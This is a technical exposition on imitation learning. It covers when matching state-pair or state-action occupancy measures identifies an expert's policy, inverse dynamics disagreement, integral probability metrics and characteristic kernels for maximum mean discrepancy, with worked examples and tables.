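We can therefore also check each state on its own. A state with n actions fails if it has fewer than n possible next states. The number of undetected dimensions is the number of actions minus the number of linearly independent next-state distributions, summed over states. In the 10 × 10 grid with four moves, only the corners fail, because two moves there hit a wall and leave the agent in place. Transition rewards therefore leave 4 of the 300 dimensions of K undetected, whereas state-only rewards leave 201.

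### Why distinct effects are not enough

In the running example, stay and switch have the next-state distributions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in state 1, and the reverse in state 2. These are linearly independent in each state, so policies whose scores match on every transition reward have the same state-action occupancy measure. Each state-pair occupancy equals an entry of ρ. For example, σ(1,1) = ρ(1,stay) and σ(1,2) = ρ(1,switch). "Always stay" and "always switch" match on every state-only reward but differ on the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2.

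Suppose we add a third action, hop, which also moves the agent to the other state. "Always switch" and "always hop" then have the same state-pair occupancy, so their returns are equal under every transition reward. But if the true reward is −1 for hopping and 0 otherwise, their returns are 0 and −10. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) covers the extreme case, in which the next state doesn't depend on the action. Every policy then induces the same chain, so all policies have the same return under every transition reward.

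The family can fail even when every action has a different effect. We can replace hop with gamble, which moves the agent to the other state with probability 1/2. Its next-state distribution is (1/2, 1/2), the average of the distributions for stay and switch. An agent that always gambles therefore has the same state-pair occupancy, 0.25 on each of the four pairs, as one that chooses stay or switch with equal probability.

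Having more possible next states doesn't always prevent this. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), which studies human feedback from partial observations, gives the distributions (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (3/8, 3/8, 1/4). All three differ, so enough samples from any one would identify it. But the third is the average of the first two, so samples can't distinguish it from an even mixture of those two.

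Transition rewards may still identify a particular expert. They identify a deterministic expert exactly when, in every state it visits, no mixture of the other actions produces the same next-state distribution as the expert's action. In the environment with gamble, they identify "always stay", because no mixture of switching and gambling is certain to keep the agent in place. They do not identify "always gamble", because a mixture of staying and switching produces the same next-state distribution as gambling.

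### Inverse dynamics disagreement

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, measured what is lost by matching state pairs instead of state-action pairs. A policy's inverse dynamics are the probabilities of each action given a transition from s to s′. The inverse dynamics disagreement is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the learner's and the expert's inverse dynamics, averaged over the learner's transitions. Writing D for the divergence and E for the expert, their theorem is

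disagreement = D(ρ, ρᴱ) − D(σ, σᴱ).

The proof compares how often the learner and the expert produce each triple (s,a,s′). Each frequency is ρ(s,a) P(s′ | s,a), and the learner and expert share the transition probabilities, which cancel in the ratio. The divergence between the two distributions over triples is therefore D(ρ, ρᴱ). Each frequency is also σ(s,s′) times the probability of a given the transition, so the same divergence equals D(σ, σᴱ) plus the disagreement. Subtracting D(σ, σᴱ) from D(ρ, ρᴱ) to get the disagreement makes sense only if D(ρ, ρᴱ) is finite, so the learner must not use state-action pairs that the expert never uses.

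For example, suppose the expert chooses between switch and hop by flipping a fair coin, and the learner always switches. Their state pairs match, so D(σ, σᴱ) = 0. The whole divergence of log 2, about 0.69, is inverse dynamics disagreement.

Yang and colleagues prove that the disagreement vanishes if the transitions are deterministic and only one action can cause each transition. The second condition is enough by itself, because it makes the inverse dynamics the same for every policy. If the learner matches the expert's state pairs exactly, it is enough that the actions' next-state distributions are linearly independent in each state. Suppose that switch fails 20% of the time in the running example, leaving the agent in place. When the agent doesn't move, the probability that it chose stay is 5/6 under the uniformly random policy and about 0.98 under one that stays 90% of the time, so these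 two policies have a positive disagreement. But the probabilities of remaining in place and moving are (1, 0) for stay and (0.2, 0.8) for switch. These vectors are linearly independent, so a learner that exactly matches the expert's state pairs also matches its actions, and the disagreement is then zero.

This example also shows the weakness of methods that label each expert transition with a likely action and then copy the labels. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) point out in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* that the model assigning these labels depends on the policy that generated its training data. If the model were trained on uniformly random behaviour, it would label an "always stay" expert as switching one time in six. Matching state pairs avoids this error because an expert that never moves cannot be switching.

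Yang and colleagues' method matches state pairs while maximising the entropy of ρ. They justify this with an upper bound on the disagreement, which is a constant minus the entropy. But in a finite environment, that constant is infinite if the expert never takes some available action. Maximising entropy is then only a guess about how the expert chooses among actions with the same effect, and the guess is wrong for an expert who always switches and never hops.

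The new method was tested in a grid where reaching the target earned a reward of 100. Each move had one version that reduced the reward by 1 and a varying number of duplicates that reduced it by 5. With no duplicates, Ho and Ermon's algorithm, which has access to the expert's actions, earned 86.0, state-pair matching earned 86.8 and the new method earned 87.3. With ten duplicates of each move, they earned 69.0, 28.3 and 49.0. The widening gap between Ho and Ermon's algorithm and state-pair matching fits the theorem. The entropy argument doesn't fully explain why the new method did better than plain state-pair matching, because choosing evenly among the versions loses as much reward on average as settling on one at random. Better exploration may account for some of the gain.

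Matching state pairs gave higher returns than matching single states on four of six simulated control tasks. On the hardest task, a four-legged robot, matching single states gave a return of −5,062, matching state pairs −1,415, and the entropy method 2,800, compared with 5,509 for Ho and Ermon's algorithm. These scores don't show how much of the difference comes from inverse dynamics disagreement. In a deterministic simulator where different joint torques always produce different movements, the disagreement is zero, so any gap must come from training.

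### Recent uses of state-pair matching

Han, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, replace the usual policy network with a planner that simulates many short action sequences and favours those with high learned reward. At the training optimum, the reward for a transition is log(σᴱ(s,s′)/σ(s,s′)), which is zero everywhere once the state pairs match. They say that the resulting policy is unique if transitions are deterministic and invertible, and that two actions with the same effect remain indistinguishable. They also list random transitions as a source of ambiguity, but the unreliable switch shows that randomness alone does not cause it.

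Their experiment with a small robot car shows why the order of states matters. The demonstration recorded the car's position and its velocity relative to its own body during a single drive around a track. A car driving forwards looks the same in this data whichever way it goes around the track, so it takes two successive states to tell its direction of travel. After training in simulation, the planner drove the real car with an average deviation of 0.17 metres from the expert's path, compared with 0.56 metres for a policy network trained on the same kind of reward. The planner averaged 0.7 metres per second and the expert 1.0, so the planner did not reproduce the expert's transitions exactly.

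*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) matches state pairs using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move. Yan, Schwing and Wang applied the same distance to state occupancies. The method, LWAIL, first uses 10,000 random transitions to learn a representation that places states close together if the agent can easily get from one to the other. It then compares the learner's and expert's transitions in this representation, so it can't detect differences between states that the representation merges.

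Trained on one expert run without the expert's actions, LWAIL reached an average normalised return of 99.1 on four simulated walking robots, where the expert averaged 106.4. The best competing method averaged 92.5, and the best one that also used the expert's actions averaged 89.9. Several methods beat LWAIL on the four-legged robot. In a separate test, adding moderate random noise to the learner's actions reduced LWAIL's average from 95.8 to 92.3, and stronger noise reduced it to 46.2. Strong noise also makes walking harder, so the larger drop doesn't measure the effect on imitation alone.

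### When the learner and expert have different dynamics

All the results so far assume that the learner and expert face the same transition probabilities. Burnwal and colleagues note that matching state pairs assumes the learner can reproduce the expert's transitions. If both have the same start distribution, an exact match is possible only if the expert's next-state distribution in every state it visits is a weighted average of the next-state distributions that the learner's actions produce there. The weights are the learner's action probabilities in that state.

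Suppose the expert's switch always works but the learner's fails 20% of the time. If the expert switches with probability 1/2, the learner can match the expert's state pairs by choosing to switch with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Their state-action occupancy measures then differ because the learner chooses to switch more often. If the expert always switches, no learner policy matches the expert's state pairs, since the learner moves at most 80% of the time.

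Matching only the state occupancy is easier but can also be impossible. The expert who stays in state 1 and switches in state 2 has an occupancy of 0.95 in state 1, while this learner can reach at most about 0.94. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives a rank condition for when a learner can match an expert's state occupancy. The paper presents the condition as necessary and sufficient, but it tests only whether a system of linear equations has a solution, and a solution may contain probabilities below 0 or above 1. In this example, the equations have a solution in which the learner switches in state 2 with probability 1.25.

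When a match exists, Viano and colleagues bound the difference in the learner's return between imitating an expert with different dynamics and imitating one with the learner's own. For state-only rewards between −1 and 1, the difference is at most γδ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the largest total change in next-state probabilities for any state-action pair. A 1% failure rate for switch gives δ = 0.02 and a bound of 1.8. A 20% failure rate gives a bound of 36, which is uninformative because returns in the running example can differ by at most 20.

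One remedy is to imitate only what the learner can do. Gangwani and Peng (2020), in *State-Only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, trained a simulated four-legged robot under half the gravity that its expert had experienced. Direct imitation worked under equal gravity but failed under half gravity. Their method keeps the five learner runs whose states most resemble the expert's and trains the learner to imitate the states and actions in them. It produced better policies than direct imitation when gravity, body density or joint friction differed between expert and learner. Other methods in the survey by Burnwal and colleagues score how feasible each demonstration is for the learner and give infeasible ones less weight.

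## Function classes on continuous spaces

A robot's position and speed vary continuously, and so do the forces its motors apply. Each single state-action pair then usually has probability zero, so a table of frequencies would contain only zeros. The occupancy measure instead assigns a number to each set B of pairs:

ρ(B) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P((sₜ, aₜ) ∈ B).

On a continuous space, the score on a reward f becomes the integral ∫ f dρ, and there is one flow constraint for each set of states instead of one for each state. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) uses this form for compact spaces (closed, bounded regions of Euclidean space). As in the finite case, the measures that satisfy the constraints are exactly the occupancy measures of stationary policies.

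### Why the finite argument fails

In a continuous version of the running example, the agent picks a number a between 0 and 1 and switches state with probability a, so a = 0 means staying and a = 1 means switching. If a policy draws a from the same distribution in both states, each state has an occupancy of one half by symmetry, so ρ is half of that distribution in each state.

Suppose one policy draws the action a uniformly from [0, 1] and another draws it with density 2a. Both score 0 on the indicator of each state-action pair, so these indicators can't distinguish the two policies, although in every finite environment they distinguish any policies whose occupancy measures differ.

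No finite list of bounded features separates these policies either. Given d features, we can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into d + 2 equal parts and add a separate constant to the uniform density on each part. Keeping the d feature averages and the total probability fixed imposes d + 1 linear equations on the d + 2 constants, so a non-zero solution exists. A small enough multiple of this solution keeps the density positive and gives a different policy with the same d averages.

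### Integral probability metrics

The integral probability metric of a family F is the largest score difference on F:

d(ρ, ρ′) = sup |∫ f dρ − ∫ f dρ′|,

where the supremum runs over all f in F. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) traces the name to a 1997 paper by Müller. The metric is zero exactly when the two policies match on F. A family determines measures if its metric is zero only between identical probability distributions. Such a family separates policies in every environment with the same states and actions, as a family with full span does in the finite case.

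A smaller family F can be enough, because all policies still score the same on any given shaping reward, which Kamoutsi and colleagues write as u(s) − γ ∫ u(s′) P(ds′ | s,a). So F separates policies whenever F and the shaping rewards together determine measures.

This condition is not necessary, even if the agent can start anywhere. Suppose the agent starts at a uniformly random point between 0 and 1, never moves, and has two actions. Let F contain every continuous reward that treats the two actions equally at the point 0.5. Two distributions concentrated at 0.5 with different actions then have the same expected reward under every reward in F and every shaping reward. But a single state in a continuous space can have zero occupancy under every policy, like an unreachable state in a finite space. This is true of 0.5 here, so F still separates policies.

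### Classes that determine measures

Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009), in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*, list several classes that determine measures. One consists of all bounded continuous functions. To see why it works, take a closed set C of state-action pairs and let

fₙ(z) = max(0, 1 − n × distance from z to C).

For each closed set C and positive integer n, there is a continuous reward function that is 1 on C and falls to 0 within a distance of 1/n. As n grows, its score approaches ρ(C). Two policies whose scores match on all these functions therefore give every closed set the same probability, and these probabilities determine the whole measure. *Any-Dimensional Invariant Universality* (2026) similarly uses Urysohn's lemma to distinguish two measures with a continuous function that is 1 on one closed set and 0 on another.

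1-Lipschitz functions, whose values at two points differ by at most the distance between them, also determine measures, because dividing fₙ by n makes it 1-Lipschitz without affecting whether scores match. The metric of this class is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. On an unbounded space, both distributions must have a finite average distance from some fixed point, or the Wasserstein distance may be infinite.

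The class of all measurable functions with values between −1 and 1 contains the indicator of every measurable set, so two measures that give every function in the class the same integral are equal. *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) uses this class to define the total variation distance. In the running example, "always choose 0.5" and "always choose 0.51" are at the maximum total variation distance of 2, but their Wasserstein distance is 0.01.

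Much smaller classes of indicators can also determine a measure. On the real line, the indicators of a ≤ t for all t give the cumulative distribution function, which determines the measure. Indicators of balls determine measures in Euclidean space, but *Characterizing metric-space-valued processes* (2026) points to a compact metric space where they do not.

The complex exponentials, or equivalently the functions cos(ω·z) and sin(ω·z) for every frequency vector ω, also determine measures. Their scores make up the characteristic function of ρ. If two distributions have matching scores on these functions, their scores also match on any bounded continuous function. Given a box that contains almost all the probability of both distributions, some continuous periodic function agrees with the original function on the box and has the same bound everywhere. Sums of sines and cosines approximate this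 periodic function as closely as desired, so the scores on the original function must agree.

Sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles between 0 and 1 take the same value at a = 0 and a = 1, so a reward family that depends on a only through them would give "always stay" and "always switch" the same scores.

### Polynomials and moments

On a compact set, the integrals of all polynomials determine a measure. By the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, polynomials approximate every continuous function uniformly, so two distributions that match on all polynomials also match on all continuous functions.

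Matching scores on every polynomial reward up to a fixed degree does not force two policies to have the same occupancy measure. In the running example, suppose one policy draws a uniformly and another chooses 0, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The averages of a, a² and a³ are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 under both policies, so the two match on every polynomial of degree at most 3. They first differ on a⁴, with averages of 0.2 and about 0.208. The second policy's probabilities are the weights in Simpson's rule for approximating integrals. Another such rule, Gaussian quadrature, gives a policy with finitely many actions that matches the uniform policy up to any chosen degree.

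On an unbounded space, different distributions can share all their moments (the averages of a, a², a³ and so on). For example, in an environment with one state where the action a can be any positive number, ρ is the policy's action distribution. Suppose one policy's action distribution is lognormal, with log a standard normal, and a second policy's density is the first multiplied by 1 + sin(2π log a). The two distributions differ, but every polynomial reward in a has the same average under both.

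The proof substitutes y = log a. The nth moments differ by the average of eⁿʸ sin(2πy) under the standard normal distribution. Multiplying the normal density by eⁿʸ shifts its centre to n and multiplies it by a constant. Because n is a whole number and the sine has period 1, the shift doesn't change the sine's average, which is zero by symmetry.

The second policy is nevertheless twice as likely as the first to choose actions near 1.28, and it almost never chooses actions near 2.12. The bounded reward sin(2π log a) distinguishes the two policies, since the first scores 0 on it and the second about 0.5. Moments determine a distribution if its tails fall off at least exponentially fast, but the lognormal's tail falls off more slowly.

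### The density criterion

*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gives a general test for whether a family F of bounded continuous functions determines measures, meaning that two distributions with the same scores on F must be equal. This holds if weighted sums of members of F, plus constants, can uniformly approximate every bounded continuous function. To prove it, suppose two distributions match on F, and let f be any bounded continuous function. For any ε > 0, one of these sums, h, is within ε of f everywhere. The distributions also match on h, so their scores on f differ by at most 2ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, their scores on every such f are equal, and so the distributions are equal.

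On a compact space, the criterion is also necessary. If the span is not dense, the Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems give a non-zero signed measure that integrates to zero against every function in the span. Because the span includes the constants, the measure's positive and negative parts have equal totals. Rescaling them gives two different probability distributions that match on F. The signed measure is the continuous counterpart of the vector x orthogonal to the span, although here the two distributions need not be occupancy measures.

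On an unbounded space, the criterion is no longer necessary. Sines and cosines determine measures on the real line, but no finite sum of them uniformly approximates a bump that decays to zero in both directions.

A neuron computes σ(w·z + b), where σ is a fixed activation function, w is a vector of weights and b is a number. If w and b can take any values, the span of these neurons contains every network with one hidden layer. Leshno and others proved in 1993 that, for continuous σ, this span is dense on a compact set exactly when σ is not a polynomial. Zhang and colleagues combine this theorem with their criterion. With a cubic activation, for example, the span contains only polynomials of degree at most 3, so it can't distinguish the uniform policy from the Simpson's-rule policy. The common ReLU activation, max(u, 0), can distinguish them, since the neuron max(a − 0.5, 0) averages 0.125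 under the uniform policy and about 0.083 under the Simpson's-rule policy.

For ReLU neurons, bounded weights are enough, because multiplying w and b by a positive number only rescales the output. Zhang and colleagues say that bounded weights are not enough for sigmoid or tanh neurons, but this is true only if the weights on the neurons' outputs are bounded too. The kth derivative of tanh(wa + b) with respect to w, taken at w = 0, is a non-zero multiple of aᵏ for a suitable small b. Differences between neurons with tiny w approximate this derivative, so the neurons' span comes arbitrarily close to every polynomial. This requires very large output weights, so the neurons' scores can determine a measure even though some differences between measures barely change those scores.

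These results depend on the weights inside the neurons being adjustable. A frozen network, as in the language-model experiments of Jelassi and colleagues, gives only a finite list of features, no matter how many neurons it has.

### Discriminators with an f-divergence loss

The criterion changes for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the practical algorithm that Ho and Ermon derive. Its discriminator D(s,a) estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner. Training the discriminator maximises the learner's average of log D plus the expert's average of log(1 − D). If D can be any function with values between 0 and 1, the maximum is, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the occupancy measures. This is an f-divergence, which compares two distributions through the ratio of their densities, and it is zero only if the two distributions are equal.

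With a restricted class of discriminators, what matters is the function before the output activation. Write D = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ), where g is the network's final linear output. If g = 0, the discriminator guesses 1/2 everywhere and the objective is −2 log 2. For a small multiple αg, the objective is approximately

−2 log 2 + (α/2) × (learner's average of g − expert's average of g).

If the averages differ, a small α of the right sign beats guessing. If they agree, the discriminator can't beat guessing, which follows from adding the bounds log D ≤ −log 2 + g/2 and log(1 − D) ≤ −log 2 − g/2. So, if the class contains small positive and negative multiples of each g, the discriminator does no better than guessing exactly when the policies match on every g. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general result for f-divergences: zero divergence implies equality if the functions before the output activation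 have a dense span.

If the discriminator in the running example is a logistic regression, g is linear in the state and action, so it can't distinguish the uniform policy from the policy that always chooses 0.5, because both have the same average action. Yet the outputs D of this class are single sigmoid neurons, and the averages of all such neurons determine a measure. For example, D = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ᵃ) averages about 0.93 under the uniform policy and 0.99 under the other. The f-divergence loss misses this difference because it does not simply compare the averages of D.

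Ho and Ermon's discriminator has two hidden layers of 100 tanh units each. When the first layer's weights are small, its units are almost linear, so the network can approximate any single tanh neuron. On a compact set, the functions g therefore meet the density criterion. But this guarantee applies to the best discriminator in the class, and the algorithm takes only one gradient step on the discriminator per round. Zhang and colleagues say that finding the best one is typically an extremely difficult optimisation problem.

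### What equality implies for the policies

If two policies have equal occupancy measures, they have the same state occupancy and choose actions with the same probabilities, except possibly on a set of states with zero occupancy. For example, if the start distribution is uniform on an interval and the agent never moves, changing a policy at the point 0.5, or even at every rational number, leaves its occupancy measure unchanged.

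If γ > 0, a set with zero occupancy has probability zero at every time step, so the agent has probability zero of ever entering it. The two policies therefore produce the same distribution over whole runs. If both policies are also continuous in the state, they agree at every state whose neighbourhoods all have positive occupancy, since a difference at one such state would extend to nearby states.

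### Wasserstein classes in current imitation methods

Early in training, an imitation learner often visits states that the expert never visited. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Jensen–Shannon discriminator can then saturate and give the learner almost no guidance. For the policies "always choose 0.5" and "always choose 0.5 + δ", the Jensen–Shannon divergence is at its maximum for every nonzero δ, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks as δ approaches zero. The survey covers several methods that use Wasserstein distances for this reason, but not all of them force the occupancy measures to match.

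Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning (WAIL) compares state-action occupancy measures using a learned function called a critic. It penalises the critic when its values at two points differ by more than the distance between them, rather than strictly requiring it to be 1-Lipschitz. With the quadratic penalty used in the experiments, the exact maximum of the objective over critics is still zero if and only if the occupancy measures match. 1-Lipschitz critics incur no penalty, so the maximum is at least the Wasserstein distance, which is positive when the measures differ. If the measures are equal, the critic's averages under them cancel and the penalty can only lower the objective, so the maximum is zero.

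Sinkhorn Imitation Learning instead computes a plan for moving probability from the learner's distribution to the expert's, with an entropy term that spreads the plan out and makes it faster to compute. Zhu and colleagues note that this term biases the distance, so it is generally not zero between identical distributions. In the running example, suppose the expert draws a uniformly, and the distance between two pairs is the difference in a, plus 1 if the states differ. With very strong regularisation, the plan pairs learner and expert points independently, so the learner minimises its average distance from the expert's points by always choosing a = 0.5. The Sinkhorn divergence makes the result zero between identical distributions by subtracting half of each distribution's regularised distance to itself, but Zhu and colleagues report that many methods omit this correction.

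The result also depends on how a method measures distance between points. Sinkhorn Imitation Learning uses cosine dissimilarity between learned features, which is zero whenever two feature vectors point in the same direction. Unlike a true distance, it can therefore be zero for two different state-action pairs, and matching would then not determine how often the learner visits each one.

Optimal Transport Reward labelling (OTR) drops still more information, because it ignores both the actions and the order of the states. It matches the states in each recorded run with those in an expert run and gives a higher reward to states that are closer to the expert states they are matched with. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then maximises these rewards. According to the survey, Chang and colleagues (2024) restore part of the order by comparing pairs of successive states. Like Ciosek's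 method, both versions end by maximising a fixed reward, so neither is designed to reproduce an expert who randomises.

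## Universal and characteristic kernels

Imitation methods that use a discriminator or a Wasserstein critic must search for the function that best distinguishes the learner from the expert, usually by training a second network. For function classes built from a kernel, a formula gives this function directly. A kernel k(z,z′) measures how similar two state-action pairs z and z′ are. Some kernels give a class rich enough that matching scores on it forces the occupancy measures to be equal, while others give only a short list of features to match.

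### From kernels to the maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel k must be symmetric, and for any points z₁, …, zₙ and any numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ,zⱼ) over all i and j must be at least zero. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/σ), which is 1 when z = z′ and falls towards 0 as z and z′ move apart.

Each kernel k has its own function space, called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space consists of the functions f(z) = Σ cᵢk(z,zᵢ) and their limits, and the squared norm of such a sum is Σ cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ,zⱼ). It is called "reproducing" because the inner product of f with k(·,z) equals f(z).

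The mean embedding of an occupancy measure ρ is the function

m(z) = ∫ k(z,z′) dρ(z′),

which gives the average similarity between z and the pairs that the policy visits. Averaging the reproducing property over ρ shows that a policy's score on f is the inner product of f and m. The difference between two policies' scores is therefore the inner product of f and m − m′. Among functions of norm at most 1, this is largest when f points in the direction of m − m′, and the largest value is the norm of m − m′. This is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the integral probability metric of the unit ball. Writing x for ρ − ρ′, its square is

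MMD² = ∬ k(z,z′) dx(z) dx(z′).

Expanding the integral gives the average similarity among the first policy's visits, plus the average similarity among the second policy's visits, minus twice the average similarity between the first policy's visits and the second's.

Kim and Park's *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding* (2018) used this formula to turn imitation into distribution matching. If the true cost could be any function in the unit ball, the learner's largest possible excess cost relative to the expert is the MMD between their occupancy measures. The learner tries to minimise this MMD. With the linear kernel, the inner product of two feature vectors, the problem becomes that of Abbeel and Ng.

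The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. Up to scale, its value at z is the average similarity of z to the learner's pairs minus the average similarity of z to the expert's pairs. Kim and Park use this function as the learner's cost. In the running example, the kernel can be 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise. If the expert always stays and the learner acts uniformly at random, the witness function is −0.25 on both stay pairs and 0.25 on both switch pairs, so the learner can lower its cost by staying more often.

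The learner has to recompute this cost as it improves. If the roles were reversed, with a random expert and a learner that always stays, the cost would be 0.25 for staying and −0.25 for switching. A learner that fully minimised this cost would always switch, and would be no closer to the expert than before.

### Three properties of the kernel matrix

In a finite environment, the kernel is a matrix G with one row and one column for each state-action pair, and MMD² = xᵀGx, where x is the difference between two policies' occupancy measures. MMD² is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Gx = 0, meaning x is orthogonal to every column of G. Since the columns span the kernel's function space, the MMD is zero exactly when the two policies have the same score on every reward in that space.

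The kernel is universal if xᵀGx is positive for every non-zero vector x. Its function space then contains every function of state and action. The kernel is characteristic if xᵀGx is positive for every non-zero x whose entries sum to zero. Every such vector is a multiple of the difference between two probability distributions. If every state is reachable, the kernel separates occupancy measures exactly when xᵀGx is positive for every non-zero x in the difference space K. In *Kernel Distribution Embeddings*, Simon-Gabriel and Schölkopf (2016) prove more generally that a kernel distinguishes all members of a linear space of measures exactly when it is strictly positive on that space.

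A universal kernel is characteristic, and a characteristic kernel separates occupancy measures because the entries of every vector in K sum to zero. A universal kernel's function space contains every reward function. A characteristic kernel's function space may need the constants added to it to contain them all, and the function space of a kernel that only separates occupancy measures may need all the shaping rewards.

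If xᵀGx is positive for every non-zero vector in a space of dimension m, then G has rank at least m, because only the zero vector of that space can satisfy Gx = 0. This gives the minimum ranks:

| Property | Vectors on which xᵀGx must be positive | Minimum rank | 100 states, 4 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | All non-zero vectors | \|S\|\|A\| | 400 |
| Characteristic | Non-zero vectors that sum to zero | \|S\|\|A\| − 1 | 399 |
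| Separates occupancy measures | Non-zero vectors in K | \|S\|(\|A\| − 1) | 300 |

Three simple kernels attain these ranks and show that the converses fail. The identity kernel is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise. It is universal because xᵀGx is the sum of the squared entries of x.

Subtracting 1/(|S||A|) from every entry of the identity matrix gives the centred kernel. The subtraction doesn't change xᵀGx when the entries of x sum to zero, so the centred kernel is characteristic. It isn't universal, because xᵀGx = 0 when every entry of x is 1.

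The third kernel is the identity matrix with 1/|A| subtracted from every entry whose two pairs have the same state. Then xᵀGx is zero exactly when, within each state, x has the same value for every action. If such an x lies in K, the equations of K imply that the sum of its absolute values is at most γ times that same sum, so x is zero. This within-state kernel therefore separates occupancy measures in every finite environment. It isn't characteristic when there are two or more states. In the running example, its MMD is zero between the distribution that puts probability 1/2 on each pair in state 1 and the one that does the same in state 2. Neither distribution satisfies the flow constraints, so neither is the occupancy measure of any policy.

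The within-state kernel compares how policies act in each state, and the flow constraints then determine the state occupancies. When there is only one state, its occupancy is fixed and K contains every vector that sums to zero, so a kernel separates occupancy measures exactly when it is characteristic. A language model that generates a whole completion for a fixed context is an example of this single-state case.

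### Criteria for continuous spaces

On a continuous space, signed measures take the place of the vectors x. Sriperumbudur and colleagues call a bounded kernel k integrally strictly positive definite if ∬ k dμ dμ is positive for every non-zero finite signed measure μ, and they prove that every such kernel is characteristic. If P and Q are distinct probability distributions, then μ = P − Q is a non-zero finite signed measure, and the integral is their MMD², which is therefore positive.

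They also show that a bounded kernel is characteristic exactly when the integral is positive for every non-zero μ whose total is zero, as in the finite case.

Checking a kernel's matrix on finite sets of points doesn't show that the kernel is characteristic on a continuous space. On the real line, the squared sinc kernel, sin²(z − z′)/(z − z′)², gives a strictly positive definite matrix for any finite list of distinct points but isn't characteristic. So a kernel can be universal in every finite environment with numerical states and actions and still not be characteristic in a continuous one.

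On a compact space, a kernel is universal if its function space can approximate every continuous function as closely as desired. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and Lanckriet prove in *Universality, Characteristic Kernels and RKHS Embedding of Measures* (2010) that a kernel on such a space is universal exactly when different finite signed measures always have different mean embeddings. Universal kernels are therefore characteristic, as in the finite case.

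The converse can fail when the kernel has no constant term, as kernels on a circle show. Suppose the state is the angle of a joint that can rotate fully, and the kernel depends only on the difference between two angles. Such a kernel is a sum of cosine waves with non-negative weights. It is characteristic exactly when every wave with a non-zero frequency has positive weight, and universal exactly when the constant term has positive weight too. The constant term does not affect the MMD between two policies, because a constant reward gives every policy the same score.

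### Kernels that depend on the difference between points

A translation-invariant kernel on ℝᵈ has the form k(z,z′) = ψ(z − z′). For a continuous ψ, Bochner's theorem says that ψ is a weighted mixture of cosine waves. The weights form a finite non-negative measure Λ over frequency vectors ω, which is the Fourier transform of ψ. Sriperumbudur and colleagues use this to write

MMD² = ∫ |φ(ω) − φ′(ω)|² dΛ(ω),

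where φ and φ′ are the characteristic functions of the two distributions. (The shared word "characteristic" is a coincidence.) So the MMD compares two policies' scores on every sine and cosine reward, with weights that depend on the kernel.

A bounded, continuous, translation-invariant kernel is characteristic on ℝᵈ exactly when Λ has full support, meaning it gives positive weight to every nonempty open set of frequencies. If it does and the MMD is zero, φ and φ′ agree on a dense set of frequencies. Both functions are continuous, so they agree everywhere, and the distributions are equal.

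If Λ gives no weight to an open set of frequencies, two different distributions can have an MMD of zero. Sriperumbudur and colleagues construct such a pair by taking a density with heavy tails and adding a small ripple made only of frequencies in that set. The ripple decays faster than the density's tails, so the density stays nonnegative if the ripple is small enough. The ripple changes the distribution without changing any score that carries weight in the MMD.

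The Gaussian kernel is characteristic by this criterion because its Fourier transform is another Gaussian, which is positive everywhere. The Laplacian kernel, which replaces the squared distance with the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, is characteristic for the same reason: its transform is also positive everywhere. The triangle kernel falls linearly to zero at distance 1. Its transform is zero only at isolated frequencies, so every open set of frequencies still has positive weight and the kernel is characteristic. More generally, every non-zero continuous translation-invariant kernel that vanishes beyond some distance is characteristic.

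The Fourier transform of the sinc kernel, sin(z − z′)/(z − z′), is zero above a cut-off frequency, so the kernel is not characteristic on the real line. It is still universal on every compact set, because the characteristic function of a measure with bounded support is analytic and can't vanish on an interval of frequencies without vanishing everywhere. For a robot whose states and actions stay within fixed limits, a product of sinc kernels, one per coordinate, would therefore be enough to force the occupancy measures to match exactly.

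| Kernel | On all of ℝᵈ | On a closed, bounded region |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Characteristic | Universal |
| Laplacian | Characteristic | Universal |
| Triangle | Characteristic | Universal |
| Sinc | Not characteristic | Universal |
| Cosine, cos(z − z′) | Not characteristic | Not characteristic |
| Linear, z·z′ | Not characteristic | Not characteristic |
| Polynomial, (1 + z·z′)ⁿ | Not characteristic | Not characteristic |

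### Linear and polynomial kernels

With the linear kernel, the MMD is the distance between the means of the two distributions. In the continuous version of the running example, a linear kernel on the switching probability a therefore gives an MMD of zero between "always choose 0.5" and "draw a uniformly from 0 to 1", because both have mean 0.5. The logistic-regression discriminator has the same weakness.

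The quadratic kernel (1 + z·z′)² compares means and second moments. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that its MMD is zero exactly when the two distributions have the same mean and the same covariance matrix. In the example, the second moments of a are 1/4 and 1/3, and the MMD is their difference, 1/12.

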